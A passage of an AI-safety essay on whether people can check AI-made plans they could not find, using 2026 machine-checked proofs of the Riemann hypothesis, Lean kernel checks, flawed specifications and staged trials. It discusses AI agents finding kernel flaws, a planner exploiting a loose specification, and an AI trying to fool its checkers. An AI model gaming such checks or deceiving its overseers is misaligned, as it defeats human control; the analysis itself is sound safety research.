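Wentworth's other objection is that people often can't recognise expertise without having it. He thinks most of the difficulty in many fields is working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which a checker also has to do. A reader objected that someone who couldn't devise a computer attack could still check whether a given attack works. Wentworth replied that good hackers also care whether other people can understand the code and change it later, and someone who has never maintained a program may not think to check for that.

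He gave a more everyday example in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His neck has often become sore at a desk because the screen was at an awkward angle. He adjusted to the angle without noticing, the pain came later, and he had to investigate to find the cause. He could test the desk for as long as he liked and still missed the problem, so testing a product doesn't help much if people don't know what to look for.

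He also doubts that proofs would solve this. If an AI gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for him, he could follow every step and still not know whether its assumptions about his long-term values were right. But a refrigerator can be worth buying without being the best one. Looking for one that keeps food cold and fits in the kitchen is much more like looking for a salesman's route of under 2,000 kilometres than looking for the shortest route.

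One commenter replied that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. The claim that checking is easier than finding compares two tasks, both of which may be hard. The hidden flaws in his refrigerator would count against it only if he could build a better refrigerator more easily than he could notice the flaws in his own. Someone else pointed out that it is easier to sit in a chair and see whether it is comfortable than to make one.

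### Premise 1 after the objections

The bus network is a counterexample to premise 1 for a town with no SAT solver, just as the roster is for a hospital in a hurry. Wentworth's examples don't answer these counterexamples. His refrigerator, for instance, is something he could neither fully check nor have built. His objections are reasons to think that people can check fewer plans than they suppose, which would make the set C smaller but wouldn't put the remaining plans in F.

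Yudkowsky may only need C to be small, though, if it contains no plan that would end the danger from AI. The theory of NP can't settle whether it does, because nobody has specified "the danger has ended" precisely enough for a computer to check a certificate. Wentworth thinks that if even one property of an AI system is both necessary for human survival and hard to check, people can't safely leave that system's alignment to other AIs. Christiano could accept this and still hope that at least one way of building the system makes the property easy enough to check. His evidence comes mostly from fields where people could test what they were given and could usually try again after a mistake.

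## Machine-checked proofs that no person could find

Mathematics is the clearest test of the claim, because a computer can check a proof completely and quickly. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. People confirmed the most famous of these proofs within a day, before anyone understood it.

### How a proof checker works

In an ordinary paper, mathematicians leave out most of a proof's steps and trust readers to fill them in. Sometimes a step that everyone accepted turns out to be wrong, as in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem. A formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps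 that they nearly always use a computer.

To check proofs by machine, mathematicians mostly use Lean, a program Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A user gives Lean a statement in a formal language, along with a proof. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

To prove in Lean that "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true", you write a rule that turns any proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P first and a proof of Q second, so the rule swaps them. Lean's kernel checks that the first item in the new pair proves Q and the second proves P. If you forget to swap them, the first item proves P instead of Q, and the kernel rejects the rule.

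Longer proofs work the same way, and they can cite theorems that others have proved. Most of these proofs build on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors.

Until recently, writing a long proof in a form a computer can check took more work than almost anyone could put in. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had translated the known proof of Fermat's last theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

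The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes all unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them. People can therefore use these checks on the work of a planner they don't trust at all.

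But the kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. The example looks like Fermat's last theorem, which is about aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and concerns only positive whole numbers. Buzzard's version is false because it also covers zero, which Lean counts as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

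People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both more than 2 and less than 2, the statement would be true simply because no number qualified, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

A machine-checked proof can also be correct but prove the wrong statement. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found about 38 cases in which the code neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

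### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, now called the zeta function. The sum makes sense only when the real part of s is more than 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume he was right.

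On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments. A four-page note came with it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the note gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November and credits Claude with the decisive idea. In the note, Alpöge also admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

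There was no ordinary paper. A prose version ran to about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician who read 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 12 years to finish it. Alpöge had first written that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said this figure was a joke.

The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib checked the code in one day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They had checked the four things Buzzard had listed eight days earlier as the questions to ask about any AI-written proof.

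1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully examined. It is one line long. For every complex number s where the zeta function is zero, if s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and is not 1, then its real part is 1/2.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran all of it on their own machines without errors and got the same proof file.
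3. **The code proves that statement.** An author could redefine a term somewhere in 17 million lines, so that a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" was really about something trivial. The volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several checkers by other people, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy, where any harmful code in the original files could not affect them.

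The fourth check was more necessary than it would have been a year earlier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes AI agents as very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, and de Moura published two accounts of such flaws in August. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a flaw instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that he has seen no AI do this unless someone asked it to.

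Breitner had nevertheless spent part of the summer supervising Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel has checked it. So an AI wrote one of the programs that checked the AI's proof, but nobody had to rely on the AI's claim that the program worked.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own results on the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that the checker con-leche checked the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. Anyone can repeat the checks on a computer with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, which is more than a laptop has but not unusual at a university.

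### Checking without understanding

Nobody could explain the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. Maier wrote two days later that still nobody could, "including the author". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a human-readable proof about fluid flow, and the least digested was the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean.

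People had therefore confirmed that the proof met its specification without understanding each step. Understanding each step is usually the weaker kind of check, so this case shows that people can do the stronger check without first doing the weaker one.

Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted the same day, was a small fraction of the length of Alpöge's proof and in a language mathematicians can read, but it was much harder to check. Masullo had worked on the problem for more than a decade without AI, and the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the draft earlier than planned after Alpöge's announcement. As Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, another mathematician had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with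 the help of AI models.

Mathematicians have begun to understand the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks the next day. He has also written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of several AI models, but the guide still relies on 13 intermediate claims that it does not fully prove. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation but left one crucial estimate unproved. Within two weeks, mathematicians understood the outline of the proof fairly well but could not yet follow it from start to finish without relying on Lean.

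The claim about plans depends on whether people can know that an answer is right before they act on it. They now know this about the Riemann hypothesis from 17 million machine-checked lines, whether or not those lines count as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that they don't, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. Many mathematicians would agree that an unreadable proof is disappointing.

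### Two more results from 2026

In September OpenAI solved another of the most famous problems in mathematics, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Its proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite in a finite time, at least in the equations. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is about a century of continuous work for one agent. OpenAI wrote its results out fully in Lean, as Fortnow noted the next day in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

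OpenAI also published a written proof, but the researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to it. Torres describes their more general warning that an AI translating a written argument into Lean may prove the same theorem in a different way. The theorem is then certain, but the written version, which people learn from, could still contain a mistake. Alpöge's release could not mislead anyone in this way because it had no written version.

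People checked an AI disproof from May 2026 by reading it. It disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any fixed ε above zero it eventually stays below n¹⁺ᵋ.

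To refute this, the AI had to show that for some fixed ε, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit. Mathematicians could follow the argument and verify it themselves without waiting for a computer to confirm it. According to the Lean website, someone had also submitted a Lean version of 1.2 million lines by July.

The unit-distance disproof is a counterexample to the claim for the same reason as ReLU. People could understand the idea as soon as they saw it, but had failed to find it for 80 years. The Riemann proof is a stronger counterexample, because people could check it even though they could not understand it.

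### What the proofs refute

Read literally, the claim that people could already carry out any plan they can check, without help, is false. A proof counts as a plan because someone can act on it to get a stated result. People checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, after failing to find one in 167 years. Of the four sets, the proof belongs to C but not to F, so premise 1 is false.

Forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and they were presumably allowing for help from AI. A defender of the claim could reply that people would eventually have found a proof unaided. They might have, but not in time for anyone who needed it before 2035.

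Nobody followed the 17 million lines of the proof, so one could object that computers checked it and people did not. But people decided what the statement should be, chose the rules of logic and ran several independent programs that apply those rules. If checking with a program doesn't count, the hospital staff who run a roster through a spreadsheet haven't checked it either. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but they did not have to trust Claude's opinion of the proof.

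Alpöge guided Claude for weeks, and an amateur might have got nowhere, so someone could also object that a person found the proof. But the claim is about what people can do unaided, and Alpöge says that Claude had the decisive idea.

Machine-checked proofs do not refute item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, because Yudkowsky restricts its claim to pivotal acts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI, so it would not be a pivotal act. It would show that people can check far more plans than they would find in time, but not that any of the extra plans would end the danger.

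### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's side had a reply to cases like this long before 2026. Arbital, a website where he explained many of his ideas about AI, has a dialogue about a "provability oracle". One speaker wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because this seems safer than one that acts. The other points out ways the answers might still do harm, and the first keeps narrowing what the AI may output until only theorems confirmed by a proof checker are left. The second speaker accepts that this would be safe, but can't see how it would save the world. The dialogue's example of a theorem the AI might prove is the Riemann hypothesis.

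The dialogue is right about how useful that theorem is. Number theorists now have a result they had been assuming for decades, and the danger from AI is as great as before and might even be greater. In the comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the announcement to a private company making a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That enrichment is too low for a bomb, but the same production line might reach the level needed.

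That comparison also shows why the word "safe" needs care, since people can trust a proof without being able to trust the AI that wrote it. The system in the dialogue is safe because it outputs only checked theorems, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that does many other things for many people. Even Lean code can be dangerous to run. Buzzard puts AI-written code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because it could in theory delete all his files.

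Theorems are still clearly useful when they are about something people depend on, such as a program that must not crash. The dialogue is about a much more demanding kind of usefulness, and whether any theorem has it depends on which theorems someone thinks to ask for.

### The search for a pivotal theorem

In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky made an exception for an AI that only proves theorems and never has to explain them to people. He said that if such an AI could bring about a pivotal act, he would be extremely interested, and working out how would immediately become the obvious research priority. He added that he wouldn't know how to build even that AI without killing everybody.

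A machine-readable proof appeals to him because a kernel can check it, and persuasion, intimidation and fatigue don't affect a kernel. He therefore sees no contradiction in a plan that is both checkable and pivotal, but he knows of no theorem that would make such a plan possible. That position is much weaker than the literal claim, and a single good idea could overturn it.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* looks for that idea in what people might achieve with AI systems that only do mathematics. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* looks for it in what users could safely get from a more general system that does not share their goals. Both searches stop because someone must first write the right specification.

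Suppose people ask an untrusted AI to design a second AI and prove that the design is safe. Lean could check the proof, however long it was, but the theorem would have to define "safe" as a precise mathematical condition, and the proof would guarantee only that condition. If the condition left out something important, the AI could supply a dangerous design with a valid proof. A request for a machine that destroys the world's GPUs and does no other harm has the same problem, because someone would have to define "no other harm" mathematically.

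Mathematicians already find specifications hard to write, even though they know exactly what they mean. The Riemann hypothesis takes only one line to state because other people had already defined the zeta function and its relatives in Mathlib, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Other statements need far more code. One of Buzzard's examples is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose formal statement depends on more than 10,000 new lines.

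Buzzard also discusses a theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom's AI system has proved it in Lean. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

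That is good evidence in this case because mathematicians already believed the theorem, and most slips in the definitions would have made the formal version false and therefore unprovable. People who specify a safe AI can't rely on this. They don't know in advance whether any design meets the true condition, and a slip might well make the formal condition easier to meet. An AI that quickly produced a design and a proof might have done so because the specification was flawed, so people should probably worry more about a quick success than a failure from a planner they don't trust.

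People could ask an AI to write the specification too, but they would then have to check it themselves, because a kernel can't. Of the four checks on the Riemann proof, only the check of the specification depended on people reading a definition and deciding whether it matched what they meant. They could take as long as they liked, because the statement was in Mathlib well before anyone had a proof.

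When both essays were written, no AI could prove anything like the Riemann hypothesis, so their proposals lacked a prover as well as a specification. The prover now exists. If someone wrote a mathematical condition that captured what makes an AI safe, we could reasonably hope that an AI could find a design that meets it and prove that it does, and that people could check the proof in an afternoon. Yudkowsky's exception has therefore become much more practical since 2021, but only for people who can state exactly what they want mathematically.

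## Why plans for the real world are harder to check than proofs

People could check the Riemann proof quickly because they had an exact statement to check it against, nobody could make the proof fail by reacting to it, and they already knew every rule of logic that decides whether a proof works. Plans for the real world usually have none of these advantages.

### Aims that nobody can state exactly

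In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a superintelligent machine whose task is to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. People who asked for this would also want the machine to leave the patient unharmed, stay within the law and not experiment on anyone without consent. Human doctors take most of these conditions for granted, so people wouldn't think to write them all down. Soares warns that the machine will do what it was programmed to do, which may be quite different from what its programmers intended. Likewise, someone who checks a plan only against the written aim may approve one that achieves it in a terrible way.

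An article from the Future of Life Institute uses the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. That score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The broom tries to maximize its expected score, so it has a reason to keep fetching water after the cauldron looks full. Another bucket might raise the probability that it is full from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, and a flood doesn't lower the score. The broom isn't hostile or trying to fool anyone, but a checker who used the same score would still approve the flood.

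People often get around this problem by checking something exact that stands in for what they want. The draft treaty between the United States and China, for example, would limit the size of training runs, and an inspector can work out whether a company has exceeded the limit. But that check doesn't show whether the limit is low enough to prevent a superintelligence, which depends on how much more efficient training becomes.

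Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much an exact test of success helps in AI research. They had AI models design experiments, which a second AI ran on a single chip for up to 40 hours. On four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0 needed about 10 percent less computing than the best human experts to reach the same score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0 needed nearly twice as much as the experts, who had been able to see their scores. An older model, Opus 4.5, got worse by a similar proportion. Four problems are too few to rule out chance. In almost every run, though, the models made up their own tests, and the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly. People who check a plan without an exact test of success also have to make up their own, and they may not find out how good it was until they have acted.

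An incomplete specification is still useful for rejecting plans. A bus network that breaks a safety rule is bad whatever else the town wants. Being sure that a network is good is much harder, even if it breaks no written rule.

### Plans that other people can react to

Researchers in automated planning usually treat a plan as a list of actions, each of which changes certain facts about the world. If people know exactly how things stand at the start and what each action does, they can check the plan by working out what each action changes, in order, and seeing whether the final result meets the goal. A plan with 1,000 actions takes 1,000 steps to check.

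Stepping through the plan once is no longer enough if other people can respond to it. Suppose the success of the town's new bus network depends on which of ten large employers change their working hours to fit the timetable. The town now needs to know whether there is a plan x that succeeds for every response y. In symbols this is ∃x ∀y S(x, y), where S(x, y) means that x succeeds if the employers respond with y. To check a particular plan x, the town has to confirm S(x, y) for every possible y.

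Ten independent yes-or-no responses can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The clerk who took 42 minutes to check a network against the 250 rules would need about 18 working weeks to repeat the check for every combination. With forty employers there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and the clerk would need 87 million years. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would finish in 13 days, but with sixty employers it would need more than 36,000 years.

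There are often quicker methods than trying every combination, but probably none is quick for every plan. Checking a fixed plan against all responses is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class coNP. This class contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is a single response that defeats the plan. Nobody knows of a similar short certificate for every plan that succeeds.

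Checking that a plan works however people respond is hard because it can require checking that a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take. A formula with, say, forty yes-or-no variables can be turned into a plan involving forty people, each of whom chooses the value of one variable. The plan succeeds if the formula comes out true and fails otherwise, so it survives all possible responses exactly when the formula is always true. A fast method for checking all such plans would therefore also determine whether any formula of this kind is always true, which would prove P = NP.

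The standard results for plans of limited length are as follows.

| Situation | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, predictable actions, nobody responds | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| One fixed plan that must survive all responses | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is at least as hard as anything in NP or coNP |
| A strategy that reacts to others over many rounds | coNP-complete, if the strategy is a short, fast program | PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory |

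In every row, finding a plan is at least as hard as checking one. Responses from other people therefore don't support premise 1, that people would find whatever they can check, but they do make it more likely that people can neither find a plan nor check one an AI has found.

These results describe the worst case, and many real plans are easier to check. If all that matters is how many of the forty employers change their hours, there are only 41 cases to check. Engineers check a bridge against the heaviest load it must carry, and if it holds, they needn't check the lighter ones. Such shortcuts are less reliable against an intelligent opponent, who will look for a combination that nobody considered and may do something that isn't on the list. If someone tried to melt the world's GPUs, for example, the owners could respond in many ways.

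People can shorten the list by predicting how others are likely to react, and language models may help. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated participants with the real people in three earlier experiments on foreign policy. The simulated responses went in the same direction as the real ones in all three, though such simulations can get the size of an effect wrong. Knowing the likely direction would help a government choose which proposals to test. But unlike a rival government, participants in an experiment have no particular reason to make the researchers' plan fail.

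### Effects that depend on unknown causes

Yudkowsky's main reasons for thinking that people can't check powerful plans are in items 28, 29 and 36 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website. In item 28 he points out that an AI smarter than people in some field will consider options they would never think of. They can't go through all of these options or foresee all the consequences of what the AI proposes. Only the unforeseen consequences make checking harder, since someone can confirm a finished sudoku without looking at the grids that failed. In item 29 he adds that whatever the AI proposes takes effect in the real world, which people understand only in part. As with a new drug, they therefore can't tell from the proposal alone whether it will turn out well.

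In item 36, Yudkowsky writes that if you showed people in the thirteenth century the correct design for an air conditioner, they still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold. The machine pumps a fluid round a closed loop. Inside the room, the fluid evaporates at low pressure and takes heat from the air. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside, where it gives off its heat and turns back into a liquid. A thirteenth-century craftsman could have followed a drawing of every pipe without knowing the physics that makes it work. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to know many such regularities that we don't, especially about human minds.

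The example is convincing about people who have only the drawing. But thirteenth-century people knew that wet skin feels cold in the wind, and a teacher could have started there and shown them the rest with simple experiments. That might have taken months or years, because they would have been learning part of a science. Given a working air conditioner, they could also have switched it on and felt the cold air.

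But feeling the cold air would only have confirmed the effect they were looking for. From about 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed safe because they didn't burn or poison people. In 1974 two chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. For more than forty years, engineers had understood why the air came out cold, but not what the gas did after it leaked.

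Soares also thinks that people can't evaluate a plan capable of ending the period of acute risk from AI. He asks what could make someone even 50 percent confident that an AGI is about to end that period in a good way. In one of his examples, the plan is an enormous string of instructions that people decode into a method for making DNA. The DNA supposedly codes for a protein factory that could build a more general factory on a tiny scale. He thinks people would struggle to confirm that the plan does this and nothing else.

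His other objection is that a realistic plan branches like a tree. An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and then decide what to make. Nobody can check the later actions in advance, because the AI hasn't chosen them yet. People who approved such a plan would have to trust the AI's thinking and its idea of a good outcome rather than the plan itself. Plans that depend on how other people respond have the same problem. A plan facing forty yes-or-no surprises must either cover about a trillion cases or leave many decisions to whoever carries it out.

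One reader replied to Soares that people could agree in advance to accept only the kinds of plan they can judge, and guessed that some of these would be powerful enough. The reader didn't name one, but Soares didn't rule them out, because he argued from examples that are especially hard to check.

### How well experts judge untested plans

In several studies, experts judged real plans before learning the results. Most of the plans came from people, and none of the studies included a planner that was trying to fool the judges.

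In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each for research on language models. Human experts had come up with 19 of the ideas, and an AI based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come up with the other 24. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored all the ideas on paper. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea and writing a short paper, and another 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects. Neither the researchers nor these reviewers knew where the ideas came from.

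| Average score out of 10 | On paper | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher before the experiments, but their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures that both studies used. After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI's ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and today's models may well have better ones.

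The study is more useful as evidence about the judges. The correlation between the overall scores before and after the experiments was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Using the first scores to pick the best ideas would have worked about as well as choosing at random. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because the sample of 43 was small and the second scores were also opinions.

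Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. When reviewers had only the written proposals, they often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting that would be. One admitted that this was "pretty hard to predict". After seeing the results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that almost nobody had mentioned before. The researcher testing one of the AI's ideas tried to use the dataset it relied on and discovered that the dataset doesn't exist.

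*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested an easier task, judging which of two research ideas had worked better. Experts on language processing were right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as chance. A language-model system trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4 percent of the time. The experts had therefore missed something predictable, but even the system was wrong on about one pair in three.

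Experts also find it hard to predict what will change people's behaviour. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), tested 54 four-week programmes meant to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists designed the programmes, and 61,293 members took part. About 45 percent of the programmes raised weekly visits, by 9 to 27 percent, but only 8 percent had a measurable effect after the four weeks. The best programme gave people tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would be most effective.

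Part of that failure was due to luck, which even a perfect judge couldn't have predicted. Each programme had only about 1,100 members, and Duckworth and Milkman (2022) warn in *A guide to megastudies* that the result for whichever programme comes top is probably an overestimate.

Other studies of behaviour found a similar pattern. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study in 63 countries, reports that academics were better than the public at predicting what would change Americans' beliefs about climate change and support for policies. But neither group accurately predicted the effect on behaviour, which was measured with a tree-planting task. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would persuade Americans to wear masks. Academics and professionals did better than laypeople, but every group expected larger effects than the messages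 had.

Specialists can also be too optimistic about work in their own field. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* collected forecasts about five attempts to repeat earlier experiments. All five failed, and only 39 percent of the forecasts that favored either success or failure were right. Such optimism leads reviewers to accept plans that would fail, even when the planner is honest.

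The most encouraging result comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts answered about 20 percent correctly, and 15 AI models answered between 14 and 26 percent correctly. The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5 percent on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable. The models, the newest of which came out in late 2025, were about 20 percent accurate regardless of how predictable they rated an outcome.

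So the experts often knew which outcomes they could foresee. People who approved only the plans they found most predictable would make far fewer mistakes, but they would still be wrong one time in five, which is much too often for an irreversible act. The overall accuracy of 20 percent probably makes experts look worse than they are, because scientists mostly do experiments whose results they can't predict. An engineer who expects an ordinary bridge to stay up, for example, is nearly always right.

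In nearly all these studies, people produced plans easily but had much more trouble knowing which would work, unlike the nurses' roster, which is easier to check than to produce. These results support Yudkowsky's doubts about checking but not premise 1, because they don't show that people could have produced every plan they could judge.

### Trying a plan in stages

People can usually carry out a small part of a plan, look at the result and decide whether to continue, as Drexler's design requires, instead of approving the whole plan on paper. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that human evaluation has a decent record in sciences such as physics and biology, where experiments expose mistakes, and a worse one in philosophy and futurism. People who work in stages only need to know that the next stage can't do more damage than they can accept or repair, which is usually much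 easier to establish beforehand than that the whole plan will succeed.

Duckworth and Milkman describe a trial of 22 text messages that encouraged people to get a flu vaccination. Nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients took part. Every message worked better than no message, and the best one told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them. The researchers could count the vaccinations within about three months instead of having to predict which messages would work, and a useless message would have done little harm.

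The results of each stage also make the next one easier to judge. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that records of earlier experiments improved a model's predictions of new ones in all five research settings it covered. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same project. They compared the models' errors with those from simply guessing that the next score would equal the last, and with the smallest errors that random variation allows. The best models were about halfway between the two. If the trend continues, models will have covered 90 percent of the distance from the simple guess to the minimum by October 2030.

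Working in stages fails if the harm appears too late. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after people breathe it in, so a builder who reviewed its use every year could have found nothing wrong for many years. Waiting longer between stages helps, but people may not have the time. If they have at most two years for a pivotal act, as Yudkowsky estimated, and each stage needs six months to show its effects, they can complete at most four stages.

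Small trials can also miss rare harm. Suppose a vaccine seriously injures one person in 10,000. A trial on 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of including no injuries, but a campaign for 50 million people would injure about 5,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one injury, the trial would need about 30,000 people. The doctors would then have to recognise that the vaccine caused the injury. Nobody can recognise the cause of an effect they aren't measuring, which is why the chlorofluorocarbons went on leaking for so long.

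If the harm is irreversible, finding it early may not help. Releasing a few self-replicating machines is a small first stage only if they don't spread. Small risks also add up over a long plan. If each of 50 stages has an independent 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent.

Some plans can't be usefully tested on a small scale. Duckworth and Milkman point out that researchers can easily assign people at random to different messages, but not to different laws, and that dealing with climate change will require measures such as carbon taxes and international treaties. Opponents can also learn from a trial. Melting the chips in one data centre as a test would give the owners of all the others a reason to protect theirs. In item 11 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that nobody gets 1,000 failed tries at burning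 all the GPUs, because people will notice.

He also doubts that trials of weak AI systems reveal enough, because some problems may appear only in systems strong enough to kill everyone. Soares adds that he knows of no pivotal act with safe smaller versions that people could practise on.

The treaty comes closest to being an exception, because states can start with promises and advance notice of large training runs before they accept binding limits, and they can abandon these early steps if the other side cheats. These steps would test whether governments keep their word and whether inspectors can do their job, but not whether the limit on training was low enough. If it was too high, governments might find out only after someone had built a superintelligence.

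## When the planner is trying to pass the check

Yudkowsky argues in item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, that if you can fully understand every effect of an AI's plan before anyone acts on it, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field. His reason is that you couldn't be that sure about a plan from a human "as smart as yourself and trying to fool you".

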